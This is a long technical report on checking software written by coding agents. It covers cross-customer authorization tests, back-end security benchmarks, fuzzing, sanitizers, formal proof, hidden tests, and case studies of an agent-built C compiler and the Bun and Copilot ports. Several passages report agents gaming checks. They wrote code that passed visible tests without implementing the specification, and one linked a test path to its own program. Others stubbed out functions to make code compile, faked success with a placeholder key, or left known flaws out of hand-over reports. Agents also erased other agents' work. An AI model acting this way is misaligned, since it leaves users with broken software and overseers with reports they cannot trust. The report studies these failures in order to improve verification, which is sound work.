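A test needs two customers, such as a bakery and a garage, to catch an endpoint that shows one customer's invoices to another. The test creates an invoice for the bakery, logs in as the garage and requests that invoice directly from the server, which should reply "not found" and return no invoice data. It then logs in as the bakery and checks that the server returns the invoice, since an endpoint that refused everyone would pass the first half. The team should repeat the test for the PDF download and for every endpoint that edits or deletes an invoice, because each may have its own query.

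This mistake is not specific to AI. *AuthProbe* (2026) reports that McHire, a recruitment service, had the same flaw in 2025. Its server checked that a caller had logged in but not whether the caller was allowed to read the requested record. An ordinary security scanner that uses one account can't detect this flaw because it has no information about which records belong to whom.

Apps built by agents often have such faults. Chauhan and colleagues found that users could open other people's private workspaces in 18 of 24 copies of the design tool Figma. The four best models built 12 of the copies, and at least 6 of those had the flaw, since the other models built only 12.

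Tests written from a user's point of view tend to catch permissions that are too strict, because these break a workflow. They tend to miss permissions that let people see too much, since every workflow still works. In Vibe Code Bench, 14.8% of the failures in applications that started successfully came from rules that stopped users from doing something they were allowed to do, most commonly because the agent had misconfigured the database's access rules.

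Reviewing the code is harder than the example suggests, because the missing condition could legitimately be elsewhere. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) lists several places for a permission check, including the query, a function deep in the application, and code three files away that runs before the endpoint. A reviewer who sees only the endpoint can't tell whether the check is missing. A language model's answer can also depend on the question. When the researchers showed a model one endpoint and asked for its authorization flaws, it reported none, but when they asked whether the code restricted deletion, it pointed to the relevant condition.

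No one has a complete list of the permission flaws in a large application to test reviewers against. *ABSENTIA* (2026) therefore tests tools on 30 publicly disclosed flaws from 25 open-source projects. It does not ask them to find every flaw in a project, because some may still be undiscovered.

An agent can write the two-customer tests quickly once a person has decided the access policy. For the invoice site, someone must decide whether a parent company may see its subsidiaries' invoices and whether an outside accountant may download them. Given a table of roles and permitted actions, the agent can usually generate a test for each combination.

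### How secure generated back ends are

BaxBench is a set of tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. Its tests check whether the application works and then attack it, for instance by putting database commands into a search field. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on 28 of these applications. With the Python framework FastAPI, 23 worked, and 16 of those also withstood the attacks. Attacks succeeded against 7 of the 22 applications on which all the security tests could run. Results were similar with another framework, Flask: 18 applications worked and withstood the attacks, and attacks succeeded against 6 of 23.

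Some of these flaws arose because nobody had given the model the relevant requirements. In a separate run with Claude Opus 4.5, Farinha added a reminder that named the weaknesses the tests checked for, and the number of correct and secure applications rose from 17 to 23 out of 28. The model could write the safer code but often didn't without the reminder. Developers can't write such a precise reminder for a real product because they can't know every future attack.

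Farinha also gave the Opus 4.7 agent security requirements from a general manual. Successful attacks fell to 3 of 17 applications with FastAPI and 3 of 18 with Flask. But the number of applications that were both correct and secure did not rise, partly because the stricter code failed tests of ordinary use. In the Opus 4.5 run, for example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". Farinha wrote the manual and made only one attempt per task, so the results are weak evidence for this remedy. They do show that what counts as "secure" depends partly on rules someone has to choose, such as the minimum length of a password.

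Opus 4.7 is well behind the best current models, scoring 71% on Vibe Code Bench against Fable 5.2's 94%. Newer models may also write safer back ends, but security does not necessarily improve as much as the ability to write working code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average pass rate on its security tasks at 56% across more than 100 models and four years, with no improvement over time. GPT-5.5 did best among the 11 models new to the report, with 68%. Veracode sells security tools, and its tasks cover code in general rather than web back ends in particular.

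### Integrations and deployment

Connections to outside services made applications much harder for the models of early 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of workflows in applications without such connections and 30% in those that needed both email and the payment service Stripe. Only seven applications needed both, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

When a customer pays on Stripe's page, Stripe later notifies the invoice application, and the two systems' records can differ. For example, if the notification arrives twice, carelessly written code may record two payments. An agent can prevent this by writing code that stores each notification's identifier and ignores repeats, and it can test the fix by sending the same notification again. A person has to decide what should happen when a customer pays too much or disputes a charge.

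When a coding agent lacks an API key, the password for an outside service, it can build a feature that appears to work but doesn't. In Columbia's journal application, the agent used a placeholder key instead of asking for a real one. Every request failed, and users saw the same prepared sentence, "Today was a good day…", in place of a summary of their entry. A developer who tested it once, with an entry about a good day, might well have believed that it worked.

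To deploy an application, an agent packages it, sets the addresses of its database and other services, and starts it on a server. Vals AI found that weaker models often got stuck because they supplied the server's address in a setting that takes effect only when the application runs, while the browser code needs the address when the application is built. The best models worked out when to supply it. The worst models also kept editing files until time ran out, leaving no working application.

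Those applications ran in a closed test environment with no real customers. For a live product, a person should control the real payment keys, decide who can access the production database, and check that the team can restore a backup. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the application with invented customer data, because a mistaken command there can't delete real invoices.

### Later changes

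Agents handle small changes to an existing web application well. The Rails Foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026) uses short, self-contained tasks in applications built with the Rails framework and checks the results with hidden tests. In September, the Rails Foundation (2026) reported that two models had tied at 92% on 21 tasks and that both had failed the same task. The foundation is preparing longer tasks because the current ones have become too easy to show differences between the best models.

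Coding agents have more trouble with changes that affect many parts of a product. Researchers at Columbia saw more failures as the number of files grew, and agents sometimes failed to update every component that a change affected. The agents also copied code instead of sharing it. In one application, the agent wrote the same connection code in two functions, so a new access token would have to be added to both.

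Duplicated business rules can do more damage. Suppose the rule that decides whether an invoice is unpaid is repeated in the invoice list, the monthly report and the program that sends reminders. If the company starts to accept credit notes and an agent updates only the list and the report, customers who owe nothing will receive reminders, even though every test of the list passes. Before such a change, a developer can ask the agent to find every place that applies the rule and move the rule into one shared function.

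Snorkel AI measures this kind of decline with SlopCodeBench, which has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints and is not limited to web applications. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 69% of checkpoints by the benchmark's core measure but 16% by its strict one. Agents can therefore get the main function right and still leave many smaller faults, which is consistent with the smaller gains that He and colleagues found in older repositories.

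Existing data can also block a change. If the company wants invoice numbers to be unique, the database will reject the new rule while two old invoices share a number. An agent that only needs to make the tests pass might drop the rule or renumber one of the invoices. It should not do either without asking the accounts staff, since the customer may already have used the old number when paying.

Old security flaws can also spread to new features. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 96 web back ends in folders next to unrelated applications, each of which had a secure and an insecure version. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an otherwise empty project, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

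Telling agents to follow the existing style, as many teams routinely would, made them copy both good and bad habits more. For GLM 5.3, it doubled the loss from insecure neighbouring code from 4.5 to 9 points. A general reminder about security made the code safer overall and reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code, but did not remove it.

The effect was much larger in C and C++ projects, where agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task. The share of secure results was on average 35 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was insecure. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, but they had rarely mentioned it when handing over the work.

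## Checking low-level code that a model wrote

Faults in low-level code can stay hidden for years, as one did in PostgreSQL's BRIN index. People who give such work to an agent therefore have to arrange most of the checking before it starts. They settle the specification, find or build an oracle, and put some tests where the agent can't read them. Afterwards, they review the code for faults the tests can't detect.

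### The specification

The compression format zstd is a convenient example. According to the blog ImperialViolet (2026), it seems to be the leading replacement for gzip, partly because it decompresses so fast. Its specification is an RFC, one of the public documents that describe internet protocols and formats. Dan Luu, a programmer who publishes comparisons of coding agents, gave agents this document and its list of known errors and asked them to write a complete decoder. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't download an existing one.

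The RFC defines how to read a valid file, but a person still has to decide how much memory the decoder may use on a file, and whether a damaged file should produce partial output or none. It helps to write these decisions as rules that a test can check, such as "for any input, return the original data or an error, and never use more than 64 MB". Without such a rule, a decoder can pass every test and still crash on a small malicious file.

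### A decompressor that passes its example files

Take a much simpler format than zstd, in which a compressed file is a list of instructions. A number below 128 means "copy that many bytes from the file". A number of 128 or more means "repeat earlier output": subtracting 128 gives the length, and the next number gives how far back to start. The word "banana" can become

`3 b a n 131 2`

The decompressor writes "ban", goes back two places and copies three bytes: "a", "n" and the "a" it has just written. An agent writes the copying step in C, where `pos` is the number of bytes written so far:

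```c
for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
    out[pos + i] = out[pos + i - distance];
```

The team tests the program on 500 compressed files, and it restores all of them.

A fuzzer then changes numbers in the banana file at random and soon tries `3 b a n 131 9`. Only three bytes of output exist, so going back nine places reaches memory six bytes before the output begins. The program copies from there and may finish normally, returning "ban" and three bytes of unrelated data. If the team has switched on a sanitizer, a tool that watches for memory errors while a program runs, the program stops at the bad read and reports the line.

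More example files from a correct compressor would never have exposed this fault, because such a compressor never writes a distance longer than the output so far. The repair is one line, and the team keeps the fuzzer's file as a permanent test:

```c
if (distance == 0 || distance > pos) return ERROR;
```

The loop also never checks that `out` has room left, so a long copy can overwrite the memory after it. Real decompressors have had such bugs. In *Why verify zlib?*, Cuoq (2013) recalls a buffer overflow that Tavis Ormandy found in 2005 in zlib, a widely used compression library. A malformed file could have made a program run an attacker's code.

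### Compiler errors and Rust's type system

The compiler is usually the first check an agent runs, and its error messages often give the line to repair. This helps explain which errors became less common when Kjellberg and colleagues gave models a C compiler. On the tasks where the compiler helped most, syntax errors fell by 75% and references to undefined functions by 87%. Cases of code in the wrong language fell by only 44%, since compiler errors on Python code don't indicate that the code should be in C. Agents can now fix compiler errors on a large scale. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Claude fixed about 1,600 of them in about 12 hours while porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser.

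How much a compiler can detect depends on the language. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, or let two threads change the same data without coordination. These guarantees cover "safe" Rust, and programmers can switch some of them off in marked blocks. In safe Rust, the banana program would stop with an error when it tried to read outside its output. One bad file could still crash a server, but it couldn't expose other data.

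Niko Matsakis, a lead designer of Rust who admits to being partial, argues in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026) that these checks suit agents well. In Matsakis's experience, an agent's code often passes the first few tests and then fails the next one bizarrely, because the agent misunderstood the logic. Types constrain all of the code, including the parts that no test reaches. Rust also closes a network connection automatically when the code that owns it finishes, so an agent can't forget to close it.

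The usual reply is that types don't catch errors of logic, and Matsakis agrees. For example, one formula in zstd adds 32,512 to a number stored in two bytes. Luu found that many agents replaced this addition with a bitwise OR, which combines the binary digits of two numbers. The results are identical for stored values up to 255, but at 256 the correct answer is 32,768 and the OR gives 32,512. Both operations produce ordinary integers, so the compiler accepts either version.

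Developers can catch some mistakes by making the types stricter. Ardan Labs' *Rust and AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a shopping function that takes an account number, a product number and a discount number, all plain integers. An agent can swap two of them and the code will still compile. If each has its own type, the compiler rejects the swap. These types used to be tedious to write, but an agent can write them in seconds. Ardan Labs sells Rust training, though anyone can check this example with a compiler. Separate types would also stop an agent from swapping `length` and `distance` in the decompressor, but they wouldn't correct a wrong formula for either.

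There is little sign that strict types make agents' programs more correct overall. When Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write zstd decoders in many languages, dynamically typed languages, which check types only at run time, did slightly better at medium reasoning effort, and results were mixed at the highest effort. Many failures had narrow causes. At medium effort, 36 of 40 Clojure programs failed tests because they used a conversion that rejects byte values above 127. The exception is memory safety. When Luu set the larger task of rewriting the document converter Pandoc, memory errors plagued the C and C++ versions.

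### Comparing outputs with known or expected results

A conformance suite, such as test262 for JavaScript, is a collection of inputs and correct results for a standard. It is a good check on how an agent has interpreted the specification, because other people chose the answers. But it covers only the cases they thought of, so it can miss rare faults. If a decoder fails on one valid file in 1,000, a suite of 200 random valid files has an 82% chance of missing the fault.

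Differential testing can use far more inputs, because an existing program supplies the expected outputs. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to port the front end of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust and required byte-for-byte identical output from both versions. The port of about 25,000 lines took two weeks, and the developer estimated that it would have taken months by hand.

Checking new code against an older program can carry over the old program's bugs along with its correct behaviour, and a new design may have no older program to compare with. The team also has to define what counts as the same result. Two correct compressors can produce different files from the same input, so the team should compare the data after decompression. Comparisons of numerical results from GPU kernels need a tolerance for rounding.

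Property-based testing requires only a rule that should hold for every input. A library generates inputs, looks for one that breaks the rule and shrinks it to a simpler failing case. For compression, the obvious rule is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. But if an agent misreads the specification and stores some bits in reverse order in both the compressor and the decompressor, the two errors cancel and the test passes, even though the program can't read files made by other programs.

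These tests can still find many faults. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a property-based testing library for coding agents. The software company Datadog used the library to find 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems. Datadog also built the library, so this isn't an independent result, and the count doesn't show how serious the bugs were.

### Fuzzing and sanitizers

Fuzzing works best when the inputs get past the program's early checks. An ordinary zstd file starts with a fixed four-byte marker, which random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that sends only random bytes therefore mostly tests the code that rejects invalid files. Better fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter those. A developer can also write a program that generates valid files with unusual contents.

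A basic fuzzer reports only crashes and hangs, so it would miss the wrong formula in zstd whenever the decoder returned bad data without crashing. Comparing every result with an established decoder's output would reveal the error.

Sanitizers help a fuzzer detect more bugs. AddressSanitizer places forbidden zones around each block of memory and checks every access, but it can miss a bad read that skips past a zone into another valid block. It would also miss a decompressor copying from a distance of zero, which reads output bytes the program hasn't written yet. MemorySanitizer can detect the use of such bytes. ThreadSanitizer looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. All three detect only errors that occur during a given run, so tests of concurrent code also need tools that vary the order of the threads' steps.

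### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone states a property of the program as a theorem, and an agent writes a proof that a checker verifies step by step. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues for this approach because AI now writes large programs that nobody formally verifies. De Moura created Lean, a widely used language for such proofs.

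AI agents have built a version of zlib in Lean and proved it correct. As Lean (2026) presents it, the theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also does not cover malformed files, because a correct compressor never produces them.

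A programmer then used Claude to fuzz this version (kirancodes, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that 105 million executions revealed two bugs, both outside the proved code. One allowed an input to make the program unavailable, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program.

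Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault that let Lean accept an invalid proof. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. According to the newsletter Computer Things, such faults are much rarer than other failures of verified code, such as proving the wrong property.

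Agents are now good at proving theorems, so people spend more of their effort choosing the right theorems to prove. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, points out that even a simple accounting rule can be tedious to state mathematically, and that developers won't wait for a long proof if it would cost more than a mistake. Proof therefore makes most sense for a small, stable component whose failure would be expensive, such as a decompressor that millions of programs use.

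### Keeping tests hidden

An agent that can read every test may write code that passes the tests and does little else. Luu found this in another programmer's benchmark, where agents wrote a small version-control program with access to the whole test suite. Many of the programs passed every test without implementing large parts of the specification.

The tests were also faulty. One passed whether or not the value it checked was right. Another looked for the program at a path where no file existed, so the Rust version failed. An agent working in Go then created a link from that path to its own program. After that, the test ran the Go program no matter which language it was supposed to be scoring. When Luu scored the Rust program properly, it passed everything.

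To avoid this, a team can give the agent some tests and keep others on a machine it can't reach. Once someone shows the agent a hidden test that failed, that test is no longer hidden, and the team needs to replace it for the next round. The team should also run a deliberately broken program through the suite to check that the tests fail when they should.

### How well agents choose their own tests

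In 2026 Luu compared 26 ways of asking GPT-5.6 Sol to implement zstd in Rust. One prompt gave no advice about testing. Others named a method or a tool, and one just added "Make no mistakes". Four further versions supplied a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent could open. Luu ran each version 160 times, half at medium and half at very high reasoning effort, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test. On average, 63% passed at medium effort, for about $3.50 each, and 77% at very high effort, for about $5.50.

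None of the methods did much better than the rest, and agents with no advice scored above average. Luu looked at what the agents had done and found that they mostly used the methods badly:

| Advice | What agents typically did |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Sent random bytes that the decoder rejected at once. Only 10 of 160 runs generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs. |
| Differential testing | Wrote the same logic twice, with the same bug. No run built two full decoders. |
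| Verus, a proof tool for Rust | Proved simple facts about arithmetic and nothing about the decoder's code. One proof assumed that three numbers were in range and concluded that two of them were. |
| Test-driven development (writing tests before code) | Wrote twice as many tests, many of them too easy. Some tested a feature with four data streams by making all four identical, so a mix-up between them couldn't show. |

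These results conflict with the common advice to use test-driven development, which Willison (2026) recommends as a concise way to get better results from agents. However, Luu's agents rarely followed the method step by step, so the experiment shows more about what happens when someone asks an agent to use it than about how well it works when followed.

A short skill that Luu wrote got the highest score. It instructed agents to think of likely misreadings of the specification and choose inputs that would give different answers under the right and wrong readings. Even so, one agent identified bit order as a risk but then tested it with data that read the same in both directions. Luu has had better results from setting up a sound test structure first and letting agents add to it.

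In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated the experiment with a newer model. At medium effort, Astra passed every hidden zstd test in more than 99% of runs, which cost about $1 each. Its fuzzing now used structured inputs and found non-trivial bugs, but because nearly every run succeeded, Luu couldn't tell whether better testing had made a difference.

Luu therefore turned to harder tasks. The specification of IMAP, a protocol for reading email stored on a server, had been too difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 80 runs per condition, Astra again did well without advice, and some testing methods made it somewhat more accurate at a higher cost.

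Pandoc was harder still, because it has to read and write many document formats. Agents could see some of the tests, and Luu scored them on others. After about 14 rounds of work on average, none of the conditions had reached 100%. This time, many testing methods did better than no advice, though test-driven development again did worse. The experiment cost about $90,000 at list prices but had only 25 runs per condition, and Luu warns that the 25 runs without advice may have been unlucky. Pandoc is also difficult mainly because of its size, so these results are weak evidence about code where timing or hardware causes the difficulty.

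In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, Luu argues that the gap between what models can build and what they can verify without much guidance is growing. As models improve, Luu attempts larger projects, on which the agents' own checks are less adequate. Luu is drawing on personal experience, and no experiment has measured the gap. The zstd results fit the claim only partly, since Astra was better than its predecessor at both building and testing. But they show that the ability to build can grow quickly, since a task that failed more than a third of the time at medium effort became almost certain to succeed within months.

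### Reviewing what the tests can't detect

Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, depend on too many outside libraries or copy data needlessly. A reviewer should also ask which requirements have no test. For the decompressor, the reviewer should check whether the code limits memory use and output size, and whether it contains `unsafe` blocks, where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety.

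Agents can do part of this review, but they tend to repeat their own misunderstandings. When Luu asked agents to audit their zstd code, 152 of 160 did so, and 151 reported a problem and changed something. Even so, many made the same mistake in the audit as in the code. The 42 runs that used a separate agent for the audit scored worse, perhaps because agents asked for help when the work was already going badly.

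A model built to search for bugs can find many that conventional tools miss. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. Over six months, the language-model system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Further experiments put the overlap at about 60%, counting bugs that both could have found. Even at the higher estimate, a team that used only one of the systems would miss many vulnerabilities.

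For judgements that no program can check, Matsakis has agents write an evidence file for each requirement. The file lists the code and tests the agent relied on and explains why they meet the requirement. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the listed code hasn't changed since. If the code has changed, the agent must reconsider its judgement. For the decompressor's memory limit, the file might list the function that reserves memory and a test with an oversized file. The explanation may be wrong, but a person or another agent can find and challenge it later.

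## Writing compilers and porting large programs

Someone writing a new C compiler can compare it with GCC, a free compiler that programmers have used for decades. Someone porting a program to another language still has the old version and usually its tests. Both jobs start with an oracle, a way to check whether the new program behaves correctly, which many other low-level jobs lack. Coding agents produced some of their best-known systems results of 2026 on these two kinds of work.

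### The stages of a compiler

Take a C function that halves a number:

```c
int half(int x) { return x / 2; }
```

The parser reads this text and builds a tree in which the division has two parts, `x` and 2. The checker confirms that `x` exists and that C allows the division. Most compilers then translate the tree into an intermediate representation, a simpler internal language in which the optimiser rearranges the program to make it faster. The code generator emits instructions for a particular processor, and an assembler and a linker turn these into a file that runs.

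The parser and the checker have clear tests, because the compiler must accept valid programs and reject invalid ones. The emitted code also has a clear test, which is to compile a program with both the new compiler and GCC, run both versions and compare the results. Test programs must avoid cases that C leaves undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest possible `int`, because two correct compilers can give different answers.

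The optimiser must leave the program's results unchanged, and the same comparison can check that. Division is slow, so an optimiser may replace `x / 2` with a shift, which moves every binary digit one place to the right. Both give 3 for 6, but for −3 C requires −1 and the shift gives −2, so the compiler has to add a correction for negative numbers. A test that uses only positive numbers would not reveal a missing correction. There is no right answer for how much faster the optimiser should make a program, so a benchmark can rank two compilers but can't show when the work is finished.

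### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust from scratch, without internet access or outside libraries. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

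Each agent ran in an endless loop and started a new task when it finished the last. To claim a task, it wrote a file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system forced the second to choose another. No agent managed the others. Carlini asked for a standard kind of intermediate representation but left most of the design to the agents.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the environment. The test program printed only a few lines, because long output would have filled the agents' context windows. It also had a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, since an agent left alone would spend hours running all of them.

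Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. The Linux kernel came next, but compiling it was a single large task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle for parts of the kernel. A script compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the script recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again. Starting with 200 suspect files and halving them each time, an agent could find a single bad file in about eight rounds. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so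 finding them required a further search for pairs.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled PostgreSQL, SQLite and the video program FFmpeg, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one that GCC's developers use to find obscure faults.

The compiler could not build every project. Its own assembler and linker were buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. On x86, Linux needs some 16-bit code to start, which must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60, so it called GCC for that part. Even with every optimisation on, it produced slower programs than GCC did with every optimisation off. The agents did best where tests could check whether the result was correct, and worst where the goal was simply to make the output better.

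Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code. Willison reports that Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate team might build. Lattner also concluded that AI automates implementation, which makes software design and long-term maintenance more important. Textbooks and open-source projects explain C compilers in detail, and the model had presumably learned from many of them, so the project did not test its ability to invent, even though it had no internet access.

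Carlini thinks the work cost a fraction of what it would have cost by hand, but nobody measured how long that would have taken. Near the end, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations but did not fully succeed. Those limitations probably came from the model more than from the task. Opus 4.5 had written a compiler that passed large test suites but failed to compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 is now well behind the best models.

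### An agent in place of a compiler's back end

A later experiment used a model for only the compiler's back end, the stages that optimise a program and emit code. Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels, and its compiler translates them into PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA GPUs. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-6 Astra write the PTX directly from the Triton source. A separate program ran each attempt on random inputs, compared the output with that of the Triton reference, and measured how fast the attempt ran. The agent used these measurements to plan the next attempt.

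The researchers tested twelve common kernels on three generations of NVIDIA processor, and tested ten kernels from recent research only on the newest. They tuned the Triton versions first, because a slow baseline would have exaggerated the gains. The agent's kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's. Simple kernels that apply one formula to each number ran within about 1% of Triton's speed. Convolution, a common operation in image processing, ran 1.17 to 2.23 times as fast, mostly because the agent's code reused inputs that Triton's code fetched repeatedly. The agent did worst on one kind of matrix multiplication, which Triton already handles very well.

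The model might have recognised a famous kernel and written down a version it remembered, so the researchers tested it with a kernel that computed the function in its name but had comments specifying a different one. They also gave it a matrix multiplication that subtracted where it would normally add. The agent followed the code each time, and it correctly translated every kernel in a randomly generated set.

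This ability is very recent. On matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97 times. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match Triton.

A compiler still has some advantages over the agent. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, while the agent needed many attempts, at up to about $15 per kernel, and each result works only for one set of data sizes and one processor. The agent can still be worth using for a kernel that runs all day. Correctness is the larger problem, because compiler developers can check a transformation once and then apply it to any program, but someone has to check every kernel the agent writes.

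Random tests can't cover every input, so Costa and colleagues also tried Volta, a tool that can prove two kernels equivalent. The original version did not support many of the newest processor's instructions that made the code fast. When the researchers accepted only kernels that Volta could verify, the best matrix multiplication fell from 1.03 times Triton's speed to 0.24 times. They then extended Volta from 42,000 lines to 60,000, and it could then verify ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. But supporting each new instruction could introduce errors in Volta itself. Volta also treats the numbers in a kernel as exact, so its proofs don't cover rounding errors.

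### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The correct behavior of a port is defined even more specifically than that of a new compiler, because the port should behave like one particular old program. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand. Bun's JavaScript engine frees memory automatically, and mistakes where the two systems interacted caused crashes and memory leaks. The team already used sanitizers and fuzzing to catch these mistakes, but Rust's compiler would reject many of them before the program ran.

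*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported Bun to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The port used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The account is unusually detailed about mistakes, but it comes from a company that sells the tools.

Sumner decided to port everything at once and keep the old code's structure, so that each Zig file became a similar Rust file. He first discussed the port with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the results into a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then traced every field of every data structure to work out which part of the program owned its memory and for how long. Rust's compiler requires this information, which was often not explicit in the Zig code. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448.

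For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection, then immediately freed memory that the library would use a moment later. The code compiled because Rust's guarantees do not extend into C, but a reviewer caught the error before the merge.

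Up to 64 agents worked at once. At first, some ran version control commands that hid or erased other agents' work, so Sumner banned those commands. When Sumner later asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

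When the agents had translated all the files, nothing worked yet. Splitting the code into about 100 separately compiled parts revealed some 16,000 compiler errors. The agents fixed them in 1,610 commits. They then worked through Bun's commands one by one, starting with a crash in the command that prints the version number.

Bun's existing test suite was the main test of equivalence. It is written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on either version. On Debian Linux it contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, once the whole suite passed on all six supported platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests.

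The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. Even if this one person's estimate is five times too high, one engineer would have needed about seven months.

The 11 days don't include the work after the merge, which involved 11 rounds of security review, new fuzzing and further repairs. On 8 July the Rust version was still available only as a preview. Sumner doesn't say how many hours people spent on this later work. The team would never have done the port by hand, so the practical benefit was a better program rather than three years of engineers' time saved.

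The Rust preview of Bun fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6, partly because the team added better leak detection after the port. Typical programs ran 2% to 5% faster. Claude Code, which many developers use daily, switched to the Rust version in June. Willison examined an installed copy and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been publicly released.

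### What broke in Bun

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, faults that the port introduced, and reports that the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one line changed like this:

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The line adds a file to a list of files to reload and checks the result. In Zig, the call that adds the file runs in every version of the program. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from the version users receive, so that version never added the file to the list. Live reloading then failed for some web projects, but developers running the debug version saw nothing wrong.

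Another fault cut the maximum number of stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, because an agent had put in 64 as a temporary value where the Zig code used 2,048. The tests stayed within the new limit, but real projects exceeded it. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust was safer in that case because it stopped the program, while Bun's usual Zig build would have written past the end of the list.

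### Porting GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub more gradually ported its Copilot runtime, the harness for its coding agents. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The old version needed Node.js, a large program that runs JavaScript, and GitHub wanted a runtime that programs in six languages could include directly.

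The port took about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component at a time in the main version of the code and shipped 135 releases along the way. The remaining TypeScript called the new Rust components through an interface called N-API (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Throughout the port, the team ran its existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, on the mix of TypeScript and Rust.

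Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, counts 128 pull requests and describes how Toub divided the larger ones among agent sessions, each with its own branch and copy of the code. For the component that coordinates sessions, a parent session started 15 others. Separate copies avoided the collisions that Sumner's agents had at first, but someone then had to combine the results.

Sumner rejected a gradual port because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub ported gradually anyway, so its users tried each new component soon after it was written, when a fault was easier to trace to a recent change.

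A faster port also gives the old program less time to gain features that the team must then port. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a typical rewrite by hand that is first estimated at nine months but can take more than two years because of these added features. An 11-day port largely avoids this problem. GitHub's port was slower, but the team moved each component only once, and the rest of the team kept adding features.

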